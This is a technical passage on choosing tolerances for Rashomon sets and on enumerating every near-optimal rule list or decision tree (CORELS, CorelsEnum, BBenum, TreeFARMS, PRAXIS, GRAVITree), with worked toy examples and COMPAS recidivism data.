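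A multiplicative tolerance can be converted to an additive one by multiplying it by the reference's error or objective. The result depends heavily on how accurate the reference is. Five percent of a 34.8% error is 1.7 points, but 5% of a 2% error is only 0.1 points. If the reference makes no mistakes, a multiplicative tolerance on plain error is zero, so only models that also make no mistakes qualify. An additive tolerance can instead be too loose when the reference is accurate. One point is small relative to a 34.8% error, but when the reference's error is 2%, it admits models that make up to 50% more mistakes.

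Fisher and colleagues note that even an absolute limit on error requires a reference model, to make sure that at least one model meets the limit. The symbol ε can also mislead, because Lockfisch and colleagues use it for the highest acceptable error itself, not for the tolerance. Their ε for one group of networks on breast ultrasound images is 21.8%, and the best network's error is 9.6%, so the tolerance as defined here is 12.2 percentage points.

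### What the data can distinguish

A model that is slightly less accurate on past data may be more accurate on new cases. Marx and colleagues therefore recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in deployment. The tolerance needed depends on how precisely the data measure differences in accuracy.

Suppose that two rule lists disagree about 11% of the 721 people whom Mata and colleagues held back for testing. That is 79 people. Only those cases can make one list more accurate than the other. If the first list is right about 43 of them and the second about 36, the gap is seven people, or one percentage point. Its standard error is approximately

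√79 / 721 = 1.2 points

A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.4 to 3.4 points, so the second list could easily be more accurate. If the two lists were equally accurate in the long run, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 36 would occur about half the time. An analyst would need about 4,200 test cases to distinguish a one-point gap from zero at this rate of disagreement.

This comparison is the basis of McNemar's test, which Lockfisch and colleagues applied to their networks. They also used a cruder method, in which they computed a separate confidence interval for each model's error and treated two models as indistinguishable if the intervals overlapped. By this standard, all but two of 1,000 networks were indistinguishable from the best in their group. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss real differences. For a rule list with a 34.8% error on 721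 people, it would give a tolerance of about seven points, because it doesn't account for the many cases on which both lists make the same prediction. The paired comparison gives 2.4 points for lists whose predictions differ for 11% of people.

With the paired comparison, the tolerance grows as a model disagrees more with the reference. The youth list contradicts the priors list on 32.5% of people, and a model that disagreed with the reference that often could trail it by 4.2 points before the test detected a difference. Using the test to decide which models belong in the Rashomon set would therefore give the largest tolerance to the models that disagree most. A single tolerance for all models avoids this.

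A small test set also makes almost any two models look equal. The 12.2-point tolerance for breast ultrasound is based on 156 test images. The tolerance was only one point for the same type of network on abdominal scans, which had 8,825 test images. A tolerance that is wide for this reason means there is too little data to tell the models apart, so it doesn't prove that they are equally good.

The training data cover more people, 6,489, so the standard error of the gap between two lists that disagree about 11% of cases is only 0.4 points, and a one-point gap looks real. But CORELS selected the reference because it did well on those same people, so part of its lead may be luck. Cross-validation, the repeated splitting that Angelino and colleagues used, reduces this problem. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples at random from the data with replacement, does something similar. Marx and colleagues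 suggest using either method to estimate how much performance on new cases could vary, and the analyst can base the tolerance on that variation.

*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the tolerance by performance. It uses near-best trees as a committee whose disagreements show which cases are worth labelling next. In its example, the models' average test accuracy rises until the tolerance reaches 0.016 and then falls. To find such a peak, it recommends training on one part of the training data and measuring accuracy on the other. This is sensible for a committee that has to perform well, but it does not show that a list just beyond the peak is worse than the reference by an amount that matters to a defendant.

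### Margins with a guarantee

Generalisation bounds replace these estimates with a guarantee, at the cost of a much wider margin. Fisher and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. To find the models that are within ε of the reference in the whole population, they search the sample with a larger tolerance:

ε + 2√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

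Here n is the number of people and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For δ = 5%, the extra margin is 3.4 points with 6,489 people and 10.1 points with 721. The guarantee applies to one person at a time. If some rule list truly within ε of the reference would give that person a different prediction, the enlarged set also contains a list that does so, with at least 95% probability. The guarantee holds only if the reference was chosen without looking at the sample.

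A guarantee for all 32,768 candidate lists at once, with a reference chosen from the same data, requires a wider margin, which the same inequality puts at 6.6 points for 6,489 people. An analyst could rule out any list that trails the reference by more than ε + 6.6 points, but with a tolerance of one point could not confirm that any rival belongs to the true set. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) develops this idea for other families of statistical models. It constructs an inner set that contains only true members and an outer set that contains all of them, at a chosen confidence level and for every tolerance at once. The sizes of the two sets give a lower and an upper limit on the number of near-best models.

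These margins are wide because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how often two lists agree. They are better for showing that a one-point tolerance is not too cautious than for setting the tolerance.

Xin and colleagues offer a guarantee against a different problem, unreliable records. If an analyst removes some of the cases and finds the optimal tree for the rest, that tree is certain to be in the original Rashomon set as long as the additive tolerance on the penalised objective is at least twice the share of cases removed. The proof depends only on the number of mistakes and the complexity penalties, so it holds for rule lists too. A tolerance of 2 points covers the removal of any 1% of the cases. Removing the 998 extra reoffenders in the COMPAS file, about 14% of its records, would require a tolerance of 27.7 points. For an error that large, it is better to correct the file and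 search again.

### A tolerance that admits a constant prediction

The error of the simplest classifier, a list with only a default rule, sets an upper limit on the tolerance. On the COMPAS training data, predicting "no" for everyone has an error of 44.8%, against 34.8% for the reference list. A tolerance of 10 points therefore treats a list that ignores all information about a person as equal to the best one. Mata and colleagues found 5,679 lists at a tolerance of 9 points and 11,446 at 10 points. They attribute the jump to the many lists exactly as accurate as the constant one. Some of these also predict "no" for everyone but include rules that have no effect, such as "if male, predict no; otherwise, predict no".

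Once the set includes the list that always predicts no, everyone for whom the reference model predicts yes has a conflicting prediction, however strong the evidence about them. In the toy data, this list makes 44 errors and enters the set at a tolerance of 14 points. The 20 people with both features count as disputed at that tolerance, although 16 of them are positive. They first become disputed at 12 points, when a list that predicts yes only for people with A and not B enters the set.

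It helps to compare the tolerance with the reference model's lead in accuracy over the constant prediction. On the COMPAS training data, one percentage point is a tenth of that lead and five points is half of it. The lead depends on the data. In the corrected file, "predict no" is right for 63.8% of people, so a rule list that was right for 65.2% would be only 1.4 points ahead, and a tolerance of 2 points would admit the constant prediction. A list trained on the corrected file might do better, but a tolerance chosen for one version of the data should still be checked before it is used with the other.

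Sometimes a constant prediction has the best penalised objective, as in an example from Xin and colleagues where the best tree makes the same prediction for everyone. When they used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, a tree with six leaves was best. A constant prediction always has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so when one outcome is rare, this measure makes it much harder for a constant prediction to qualify for the Rashomon set.

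If the uncertainty in the data requires a tolerance wide enough to admit the constant prediction, there are too few data to show that the reference list is better than that prediction, and narrowing the tolerance would only hide this.

### Showing several tolerances

Sampling error suggests a minimum tolerance, and the error of a constant prediction suggests a maximum, but no calculation yields a single correct value between them. The choice depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for other benefits, such as a simpler list. A developer who picks the tolerance after seeing the results can make disagreement look small or large.

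Marx and colleagues plot their measures of disagreement across a range of tolerances. Readers can look up the disagreement at the tolerance they prefer, whether half a point or two points, and see whether a small change in tolerance would alter the result. For rule lists, this takes little extra work once an algorithm has found every list within the largest tolerance of interest. That set contains the sets for all smaller tolerances, so the analyst only has to sort the lists by error and move the cut-off.

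## Finding every rule list within the tolerance

The most direct way to find a Rashomon set is to write out every rule list in the class, count each list's mistakes, and keep the lists within the limit. The toy dataset of 100 people is small enough for this. With the terms A, B and "A and B" and a maximum length of three, there are 62 ways to write a list: 2 with only a default rule, 12 with one rule above the default, and 48 with two. This soon becomes impractical for larger problems. Angelino and colleagues designed CORELS for about 1,000 terms and up to ten rules above the default, which allows roughly 10³⁰ sequences of terms. Exact search is feasible only when we can tell from a partly built list that no way of completing it will be good enough.

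### How CORELS finds one optimal list

CORELS builds lists from the top down, starting with an empty prefix (the prefix is the part of a list above the default rule) and adding one term at a time. It keeps unfinished prefixes in a queue. A rule catches the people who satisfy its term and no earlier one. CORELS gives each rule the majority label among the people it catches, and the default rule the majority label among everyone left. It then computes the list's penalised objective and compares it with the best one so far.

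Most of the savings come from a lower bound. Once a rule has caught someone, no later rule can change that person's prediction, so every list that begins with a prefix repeats all the prefix's mistakes. At best, the rest of the list is right about everyone else. For a dataset of n people, therefore:

objective of any list starting with the prefix ≥ (mistakes of the prefix) / n + λ × (rules in the prefix + 1)

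The extra 1 is for the default rule. If the bound is no lower than the best objective found so far, CORELS discards the prefix and every list that begins with it. When the queue is empty, CORELS has examined or ruled out every list, so the best one it found is optimal. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS generally found an optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

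When CORELS adds a rule to a prefix, the new bound is the old bound plus λ plus the share of people whom the new rule catches and misclassifies. Checking the longer prefix therefore takes little computation, because CORELS only has to examine the people the new rule catches.

A stronger bound also includes the mistakes that no list can avoid, because people who satisfy exactly the same terms can have different outcomes. The toy data has 30 such mistakes. With λ = 0.01, each rule adds as much to the objective as one mistake, so the A list's objective, measured in mistakes, is 30 + 2 = 32. The objective is at least 30 + 3 = 33 for any list of length three or more, and at least 45 for a list with only a default rule. Among the other lists of length two, the A-and-B list has the lowest objective, 34. The A list is therefore optimal, and the search can stop without trying any list of length three.

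### Shortcuts that lose good lists

A search for all good lists must replace the best objective so far with a fixed limit, the reference model's error plus the tolerance, and discard a prefix only if its lower bound exceeds that limit. Both lower bounds remain valid because they hold for every list that starts with the prefix. If plain error decides membership, the search leaves out the penalty for length. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) makes the same change to the pruning threshold in a search for the best linear model with few variables, which can then collect all the near-best models without further changes.

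Several other shortcuts in CORELS work only when the goal is a single optimal list. The most powerful one concerns the order of rules. If two prefixes catch the same people, any rules placed below them will have the same effect, so the prefix with more mistakes cannot lead to a better list, and CORELS discards it. However, the discarded prefix can still lead to a list within the tolerance. In the toy data, "if A, predict yes; otherwise, if B, predict no" makes 22 mistakes on the 60 people with at least one feature. "If B, predict yes; otherwise, if A, predict yes" catches the same 60 people and makes 24 mistakes, so CORELS discards it. With "predict no" as the default, this prefix becomes the A-or-B list, which makes 32 mistakes in total and belongs in the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 2 points.

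Doing without this shortcut makes the search much larger. Angelino and colleagues calculate that it reduces the number of prefixes by a factor of about 23 for 100 terms and five rules, and by a factor of about 360,000 for 1,000 terms and ten rules. Without it, they could not solve most problems of reasonable size.

Majority labels cause a similar problem. At a tolerance of 12 points, the toy Rashomon set includes a classifier that predicts yes only for people with A and not B. It predicts no for the 20 people with both features, 16 of whom are positive. CORELS would never produce this classifier from these terms, because whichever rule applies to those 20 people covers mostly positives and would be labeled yes. A search for every good list must try both labels for each rule, so it has to consider four versions of every two-rule prefix instead of one.

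CORELS also requires each rule to catch at least a share λ of the people. With λ = 0.015 and 6,489 people, that is 98 people, the number of mistakes a rule has to remove to offset its penalty. An optimal list has no rule that catches fewer, but a near-optimal list might. The proof by Angelino and colleagues adapts easily to show that if a list's penalised objective is within ε of the optimum, each of its rules catches at least a share λ − ε. At a tolerance of one point, the minimum falls to 33 people, and at 1.5 points or more it disappears. If membership depends on plain error, this argument gives no minimum at any tolerance, because an unnecessary rule adds no penalty. For the same reason, the search then needs an explicit cap on length.

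### Solving again without a used term

One way to get more than one list is to run CORELS repeatedly on fewer terms. Hara and Ishihata (2018), in *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models*, do this with a scheme that Lawler published in 1972. It returns the K best lists that it can find, in order:

1. Run CORELS with all the terms and put the resulting list in a queue ordered by objective.
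2. Take the best list out of the queue and output it, unless it is a repeat.
3. For each term in that list, run CORELS again without the term and put the new list in the queue. Any terms removed earlier on the way to that list stay out.
4. Return to step 2 until there are K lists or the queue is empty.

On the toy data with λ = 0.01, the first run returns the A list, with an objective of 0.32. With A removed, CORELS returns the A-and-B list (0.34). With "A and B" also removed, it returns the B list (0.36). With no terms left, it returns the default rule alone (0.45), and the queue is then empty.

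The method never finds the A-or-B list, even though that list has a better objective (0.35) than the B list. The A-or-B list needs the term A, and whenever A is available, CORELS returns the A list instead. Hara and Ishihata's proof that their method misses no lists covers only those that CORELS would return for some selection of terms. The method also returns at most one list for each set of terms.

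This suits their purpose of letting users choose among models with different terms, or suggesting several possible explanations of the data, but it is less suitable for measuring disagreement. At a tolerance of 2 points, the method finds the A list and the A-and-B list, which disagree about the 20 people with only A. It misses the A-or-B list, which disagrees with the A list about the 20 people with only B, so an auditor who relied on the method would find only half of the people whose predictions are in dispute.

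Memory also limits the method. It has to store the sets of terms it has already used, and each output can add several lists to the queue, so its memory use grows in proportion to K. Mata and colleagues object that K can grow exponentially with the maximum length. Individual runs of CORELS can also need a lot of memory. When Hara and Ishihata tried to learn rule lists that separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, CORELS needed too much memory to find even the first optimal list.

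### How CorelsEnum works

Mata and colleagues designed CorelsEnum to list the whole Rashomon set without storing it. CORELS supplies the reference model, which sets the search limit. In the pseudocode below, `limit` is the largest number of mistakes allowed, `max_length` includes the default rule, and `min_people` is the smallest number of people a rule may catch.

```
search(prefix, terms):
    for each label y in {yes, no}:
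        list = prefix + "otherwise, predict y"
        if mistakes(list) <= limit:
            output list

    if prefix has max_length - 1 rules:
        return

    for each term t in terms:
        for each label y in {yes, no}:
            new = prefix + "if t, predict y"
            if the new rule catches fewer than min_people:
                skip                      # support
            if new repeats an earlier prefix with
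               same-label neighbours in another order:
                skip                      # symmetry
            if mistakes of new, ignoring everyone
               it has not caught, > limit:
                skip                      # lower bound
            search(new, terms without t)

search(empty prefix, all terms)
```

The stopping rule here differs slightly from the published pseudocode, which would allow lists longer than the maximum if the default rule counts towards length. The pseudocode also includes only the length and lower-bound checks. Mata and colleagues describe the other two checks in their text.

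The search is depth-first. It follows one prefix down to the maximum length, then backs up and tries the next term. It needs to store only the data, the terms and the prefixes on the current path, so its memory use is at most proportional to n + |T| + ℓ², where |T| is the number of terms and ℓ is the maximum length. The number of lists found does not affect memory use, because the program can write each list to a file and then remove it from memory.

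The running time is at most proportional to n × 2^ℓ × |T|^(ℓ−1), which is the number of people multiplied by the number of ways to choose the labels and terms. Each extra rule multiplies this limit by 2|T|. CorelsEnum solves the memory problem, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the length of the rule list.

The symmetry check is much weaker than the order shortcut in CORELS, but it loses no classifiers on its own. If neighbouring rules have the same label, reordering them changes no predictions, so CorelsEnum needs only one of the orders.

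### A search by hand

With the A list as the reference and a tolerance of 2 points, the limit for the toy data is 32 mistakes. The table shows the effect of the lower bound, ignoring support and symmetry. Each row lists a different first rule and the second rules that would take the prefix over the limit.

| First rule | Mistakes so far | Second rules that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| If A, predict yes | 13 | None |
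| If A, predict no | 27 | If B, predict yes (38); if B, predict no (36) |
| If B, predict yes | 15 | None |
| If B, predict no | 25 | If A, predict yes (34); if A, predict no (36) |
| If A and B, predict yes | 4 | None |
| If A and B, predict no | 16 | None |

The prefix "if B, predict no" catches 40 people, 25 of whom are positive, so it makes 25 mistakes. Adding either default label exceeds the limit of 32, since "predict no" brings the total to 44 and "predict yes" to 66. But the prefix alone is below the limit, so CorelsEnum cannot yet rule out a longer list. It next adds "if A, predict yes", which catches the 20 people with only A and is wrong about nine of them. The prefix now has 34 mistakes, so CorelsEnum discards it without trying either default label.

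The lower bound saves little here. CorelsEnum still tests 54 of the 62 lists, because the bound counts no mistakes on people the rules so far don't cover. With the stronger bound from CORELS, it would test 30 and still find every list within the limit. For example, after "if B, predict no", any list must make at least 9 more mistakes on the people with only A and 8 more on those with neither feature, bringing the total to at least 42. The search could therefore discard this prefix immediately, along with the other two whose first rule predicts no. Mata and colleagues use only the weaker bound, so adding the stronger one would be a simple improvement to CorelsEnum.

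### Ten written lists, three classifiers

Ten written lists qualify, but they define three distinct classifiers. All ten end with the default "predict no", which the table omits.

| Distinct classifier | Errors | Rules above the default |
|---|---|---|
| A list | 30 | A: yes |
| | | A: yes, then B: no |
| | | A: yes, then A and B: yes |
| | | A: yes, then A and B: no |
| | | A and B: yes, then A: yes |
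| A-and-B list | 32 | A and B: yes |
| | | A and B: yes, then A: no |
| | | A and B: yes, then B: no |
| A-or-B list | 32 | A: yes, then B: yes |
| | | B: yes, then A: yes |

The symmetry check removes two of the ten lists. It keeps only one way to write the A-or-B list, and only one of the two lists that predict yes for both A and "A and B". A minimum support of one person removes the two lists in which "A and B" comes after A, because the rule for A has already applied to everyone who has both features. Together, the two checks leave six or seven lists, depending on which order the symmetry check keeps, and these still represent all three classifiers.

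A higher minimum, such as the 25 people considered earlier, removes classifiers as well as duplicates. Here, a minimum of 25 would leave only the plain A list. Any report of a Rashomon set's size should therefore state the minimum.

The two checks can also interfere with each other. Suppose 40 people satisfy one term, 30 satisfy another, and 27 satisfy both. If the 40-person term comes first, the other rule catches only 3 more people. In the opposite order, the rules catch 30 and 13. If each rule must catch at least 10 people, only the second order is allowed. A symmetry check that ignores support might keep the forbidden order and discard the allowed one, so the search would lose a valid classifier. To avoid this, a program should check support first and discard an order as a duplicate only if the order it keeps also passes the support check.

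Some duplicates remain after both checks. For example, "A: yes, then B: no" gives the same predictions as the plain A list, because people who reach the second rule would get "no" from the default anyway. The surest way to find such duplicates is to record each list's predictions for everyone in the data and merge the lists whose predictions match. With 6,489 people and one bit per prediction, storing the predictions of 23,354 lists would take about 19 megabytes. That is a small amount, but CorelsEnum was meant to avoid memory use that grows with the number of lists.

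Rule lists that make the same predictions on the training data may still make different predictions for new people. If everyone in a dataset is an adult, the conditions "aged 18 to 20" and "under 21" are true of the same people, but only "under 21" is true of a 17-year-old. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) compares decision trees by their logic rather than their predictions on the training data, by rewriting each tree in a standard form. It finds many trees with identical logic in the Rashomon sets for four datasets, including COMPAS.

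Duplicates can make a Rashomon set much larger. With 64 terms and a maximum length of three, there are 2,081 ways to write "predict no for everyone" using only rules that predict no, even after the symmetry check. These duplicates, or slightly fewer if some fail the support check, would account for over a third of the increase in Mata and colleagues' count when the tolerance rises from 9 to 10 points.

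Duplicates do not change whether any list contradicts the reference model about a given person, but they change the share of lists that contradict it. In the toy data, two of the ten written lists (20%) contradict the A list about people with only B, compared with one of the three distinct classifiers (33%). The 20% figure depends on how many ways each classifier can be written with the available terms, which has nothing to do with the person.

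### The speed test

Mata and colleagues compared CorelsEnum with Hara and Ishihata's method on the COMPAS training data. They programmed both in Python, used 64 terms and a maximum length of three, and set λ to 0.015.

| | CorelsEnum | Hara and Ishihata's method |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1,058 seconds | 6,021 seconds |
| Lists found | 23,354 | 40 |
| Memory | 202.4 MB | 209.3 MB |

They describe CorelsEnum as about 5.7 times faster, which is the ratio of the total running times. The ratio of the times per list is more than 3,000. Neither ratio is very informative, because the methods do different jobs. Hara and Ishihata's method solves a new optimisation problem for each candidate and returns lists in order of quality, while CorelsEnum checks lists one after another and returns them unsorted. Someone who wants the best five lists with different terms doesn't need the other 23,349.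 In this test, Hara and Ishihata's method could have returned at most 2,081 lists, however long it ran, because 64 terms form only 2,081 sets of two or fewer.

In their introduction, Mata and colleagues attribute the 23,354 lists to a tolerance of 15 points, but in their results they attribute them to a search with no error limit. Only the search with no limit could have found that many. Reversing every label in a list turns its correct predictions into mistakes and vice versa, so for every list with an error below 50% there is another with an error above 50%. A tolerance of 15 points sets the limit at 49.8%, so at most half the class, fewer than 17,000 lists, can qualify.

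CorelsEnum wrote out 23,354 rule lists, which is 96% of the 24,450 possible lists of length three or less with 64 terms that remain after the symmetry check. The support check probably removed the rest. With no error limit, the lower bound discarded nothing, so the run time of 1,058 seconds is close to a worst case for this class. A search with a tolerance of one point should take less time, but Mata and colleagues timed only the unlimited search.

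The reason the older method stopped at 40 lists is also open to question. Mata and colleagues say that time ran out. However, Hara and Ishihata had run it on the same training data with the same penalty but all 155 terms, and their queue was empty after exactly 40 lists, so the method may have run out of lists again. A real timeout fits the reported objective values better. Mata and colleagues report that the top 40 lists had the same objective values for both methods, whereas a run that empties the queue ends with the default rule alone, and far more than 40 lists should have a better objective than that.

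Memory use was nearly equal, so storing the results was not yet a problem at 40 lists. CorelsEnum's memory advantage should matter only for much larger sets, which this test did not include.

### Rule sets without an order

A rule set is a similar model whose terms have no order. It predicts yes for anyone who satisfies at least one term and no for everyone else. The priors list and the youth list could both be written as rule sets, because all their rules above the default predict yes. The New York list could not be written as a rule set with the same terms, because it has a rule predicting no between a rule predicting yes and a default of yes.

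Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, present BBenum, an exact search for rule sets. It numbers the candidate rules and extends a set only with rules numbered higher than those already in it, so it reaches each set once instead of once for every order of its rules. On the toy data, only four rule sets with at most two rules make 32 errors or fewer, compared with ten rule lists, and the sets and lists represent the same three classifiers. The four sets still include one duplicate, because the set containing A and "A and B" makes the same predictions as the set containing only A.

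BBenum uses the penalised objective, and its lower bound works much like the one in CORELS. Adding a rule can change a prediction from no to yes but never from yes to no. The bound therefore counts false positives (negative cases predicted as yes), which remain as the set grows, but not missed positives, which a later rule may cover. BBenum also does not extend a set if the lower bound plus the penalty for one more rule exceeds the limit.

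Another of BBenum's checks, on the size of the set, is wrong as printed because it counts the penalty for each rule twice. With a penalty of 0.1 per rule and a limit of 0.3, it would reject a two-rule set that makes no mistakes, although that set's objective is 0.2. Anyone implementing BBenum should correct this check or leave it out. The error apparently did not affect the published tests, where BBenum found the same number of sets as a general-purpose constraint solver on all four datasets.

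In the test on credit data, with 30 candidate rules, BBenum found all 2,807 qualifying sets in 0.07 seconds. The constraint solver took 19 seconds, and a search without pruning took more than eight and a half hours. Not all of the sets were good models, because the limit on the objective was 0.8, much looser than the 0.44 or so that predicting no for everyone would have scored.

The comparison with CorelsEnum is also uneven. BBenum added a penalty of 0.1 for each rule, so its lower bound rose quickly as rule sets grew. CorelsEnum scores lists by error alone, so its lower bound rises only when a rule misclassifies examples. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that finding the whole Rashomon set is #P-hard even for rule sets, so no known method is fast in every case. They left rule lists to future work.

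### When exact search becomes too slow

In the speed test, CorelsEnum took about 0.045 seconds per list. At that rate, searching all 155 COMPAS terms with a maximum length of three would take up to two and a half hours. Raising the maximum length to four would take up to two days with 64 terms and up to a month with 155. These estimates assume that the search discards nothing. Faster code would shorten these times, but allowing another rule or two would cancel the gain. Mata and colleagues left lists of length four or more to future work. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) still describes exact methods for rule-based models as scaling poorly with the tolerance, the number of candidate rules and the maximum length.

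A narrow tolerance helps less when outcomes are noisy. The reference list for COMPAS misclassifies 34.8% of people, so at a tolerance of one percentage point, a list can make up to 2,323 mistakes. CorelsEnum's lower bound cannot rule out a prefix that catches fewer than 2,323 people, even if the prefix is wrong about all of them. Noisy data can therefore slow exact search as well as enlarge the Rashomon set. The stronger bound would help most here, because it counts unavoidable mistakes among people the prefix has not yet caught.

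Exact methods are also specific to a class of models. A falling rule list, for example, must order its rules by decreasing risk, and Angelino and colleagues warn that even the basic support bounds in CORELS do not hold for such lists. *Falling Trees* (2026) found no existing method for computing the Rashomon set of falling rule lists, so it built an approximate one for comparison. For ordinary rule lists, Heile and colleagues prove that a modified version of their decision-tree search would return every list within the tolerance, along with other models, but they used faster, approximate pruning in their own work on trees.

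## Estimating the set when it is too large to list

The table extends the estimates of CorelsEnum's running time to lists of length six, again assuming that the search discards nothing. The numbers of lists are upper limits.

| Maximum length | Lists with 64 terms | Time | Lists with 155 terms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32,768 | 25 minutes | 192,200 | 2.4 hours |
| 4 | 4.2 million | 2 days | 60 million | 1 month |
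| 5 | 537 million | 9 months | 18 billion | 26 years |
| 6 | 69 billion | 98 years | 5.7 trillion | 8,200 years |

The Rashomon set itself can be too large to list. On COMPAS data, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² decision trees whose penalised objective was within 15% of the best.

A modified tree search can still guarantee finding every qualifying rule list, whereas training on many samples of the data guarantees at most that each list found is probably a good one.

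### Rule lists as one-sided trees

Because a rule list is a one-sided decision tree, a search for trees can also find rule lists. A list of length six, counting the default rule, corresponds to a tree of depth five because the default rule has no condition. The search can also handle conditions that join features with "and" if the analyst adds a column to the data for each one.

Tree searches are fast partly because they reuse work. The people left after a rule for A and a rule for B are the same whichever rule comes first. CorelsEnum repeats the search for ways to finish the list each time it reaches this group. CORELS avoids the repetition by keeping only the best prefix, which loses good lists. A tree search can instead solve the remaining group once, store every good ending, and attach these endings to each prefix that leads to the group. Five rules can be ordered in 120 ways, so this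 can save a great deal of work.

TreeFARMS, Xin and colleagues' algorithm, was the first to find the whole Rashomon set of sparse decision trees on real data. It stores shared parts of trees only once and can draw trees at random from the stored set when there are too many to examine. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that is up to 100 times faster and produces trees in order from best to worst, so a user who stops it early still has the best ones. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, search continuous features directly instead of relying on a few preset cut-offs. They found that searching with coarse cut-offs can miss good trees and hide conflicting predictions.

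An analyst can get rule lists from any of these methods by keeping only the one-sided trees. With 44 yes-or-no features, there are more than 10¹¹ ways to write a one-sided tree of depth five. Yet on COMPAS data with that many features, TreeFARMS took 65 seconds to find its set of trees, and SORTeD took 7. Both searches used a penalty of two percentage points per leaf and a tolerance of 3% of the best objective, settings that rule out most long lists. A smaller penalty and a wider tolerance produced the 10¹² trees mentioned above.

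### Pruning with quick completions

PRAXIS, a tree search by Heile and colleagues, is faster still because it does not need to find the best possible tree for each branch. Its limit applies to a tree's cost, which is its mistakes plus the charges for its leaves. For each group of people it reaches, PRAXIS follows these steps:

1. Record "predict yes" or "predict no" for the whole group if the cost is within the limit.
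2. For each feature, split the group in two and use a quick algorithm to find one good tree for each part.
3. Discard the split if the costs of these two trees add up to more than the limit.
4. Otherwise, search each part in the same way. The limit for one part is the overall limit minus the cost of the best tree known for the other. If a better tree turns up for one part, raise the other part's limit and search it again.

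The default quick algorithm tries every split and completes both parts greedily, choosing the split that looks best at each step without looking further ahead. It keeps the split with the lowest total objective value and repeats the process in each part.

PRAXIS returns only trees within the limit, but it can miss some of them. The quick tree for a group may be worse than the best one, so step 3 can discard a split that would have stayed within the limit with the best trees. This seems to be rare in practice. Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with exact methods on 22 datasets, using a maximum depth of five and a tolerance of 3%. On average, it found at least 98% of the qualifying trees on every dataset. On COMPAS, it found all of them in 0.09 seconds. On a dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, compared with 34 hours for SORTeD.

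These percentages cover trees of all shapes. If only a few of the qualifying trees are one-sided, PRAXIS could find 98% of the trees and still miss more than 2% of the rule lists.

A larger limit can compensate for a weak quick algorithm. If the quick tree for any group never has an objective value more than c times that of the best possible tree, PRAXIS is certain to return every tree whose objective value is at most the limit divided by c. With c = 1.02, a limit of 408 would ensure that PRAXIS returns every tree with an objective value up to 400. However, the analyst would have to know c, which is difficult to establish for a heuristic.

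### A version that keeps every rule list

In an appendix, Heile and colleagues change step 3 so that PRAXIS is guaranteed to keep every qualifying rule list without needing such knowledge. The modified step discards a split only if the smaller of the two objective values is greater than the limit minus the penalty for one leaf. The guarantee requires only that the quick algorithm do at least as well as giving everyone in a group the majority label.

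This works for any rule list within the limit. The list's first rule makes a single prediction for everyone it catches, so its objective value for those people is at least as high as the quick tree's. The rest of the list adds at least the penalty for one leaf. The quick tree's value for the people caught is therefore at most the limit minus one leaf penalty. The smaller of the two trees' values cannot exceed this, so the search keeps the split. It then has enough of the limit left to find the rest of the list, and the same argument applies to every later rule.

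Adding the two costs does not guarantee this, because the total also depends on the quick tree for the people the first rule does not cover. That tree may be much worse than the best way to finish the list.

The difference shows in the example where 25 people have each combination of A and B, and only those with exactly one feature are positive. Here the terms are A, B and "A and B", the penalty for each leaf equals one mistake, and the limit is 10. The four-rule list given earlier makes no mistakes, so its penalized error is 4. The quick algorithm is the weakest one allowed, which gives each group its majority label.

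The first rule, "if A and B, predict no", applies to 25 people and makes no mistakes, so it adds 1 to the total. Of the other 75 people, 50 are positive, so giving them all the majority label adds 25 + 1 = 26. The total is 27, and ordinary PRAXIS discards the split. It also discards a first split on A or on B, each of which has a total of 52, and it finds no tree.

The modified version compares only the smaller cost, 1, with 10 − 1 = 9, and keeps the split. This leaves 9 for the other 75 people. "If A, predict yes" costs 1, and the last two rules cost 1 each, so the search finds the whole list. It still discards a first split on A, because both parts cost 26 and no list that starts with that split can be within the limit.

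This example understates how well ordinary PRAXIS works, because PRAXIS's default quick algorithm would have found the right way to finish the list. The modified version can also waste time on groups that lead to no tree within the limit, while ordinary PRAXIS explores only splits for which it has already found such a tree.

The analyst must still remove the trees that are not rule lists from the modified version's output. If none of the remaining lists gives a person a different prediction from the reference model's, no qualifying list of that length does. The ordinary version cannot show this, no matter how many trees it finds.

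### Falling rule lists

Another way to make the set smaller is to search only falling rule lists, whose rules are in order of decreasing risk. A rule's risk is the share of positives among the people it catches. The first few rules catch the highest-risk people, which is convenient for a clinician who must see the most urgent patients first.

*Falling Trees* introduces GRAVITree, an algorithm that finds near-optimal trees with the same property. Its objective is the training error plus a penalty, μ, for every question with further questions on both branches. With μ = 1, one such question adds as much to the objective as misclassifying everyone, so none of the near-optimal trees contains one, and the output is a set of falling rule lists. The objective does not penalize length, so the search needs a maximum depth and a minimum number of people per leaf.

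The falling requirement also makes pruning easier. In the original toy data, the risk is 28% for people without A and 67.5% for people with A. Suppose the first rule catches everyone without A. No matter how the later rules divide the people with A, at least one group must have a risk of 67.5% or more, so the risks cannot fall from each rule to the next. GRAVITree can discard every list that starts with this rule without examining any of them.

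GRAVITree found small sets, with an average of 155 falling rule lists across five splits of COMPAS and fewer than 30 on each of the other 20 datasets. To reuse earlier computations, it sometimes rounds the highest risk it allows, but *Falling Trees* reports that this has little effect on the size of the set.

Predictions may still be unsettled even when the set of falling lists is small. If each rule predicts the majority label, a falling list must put all its "yes" rules before its "no" rules, which excludes many ordinary rule lists. On COMPAS, the falling lists had an average test error of 34.9%, and the falling trees that could branch averaged 33.1%. An ordinary list might be just as accurate as the falling lists and contradict all of them about a person.

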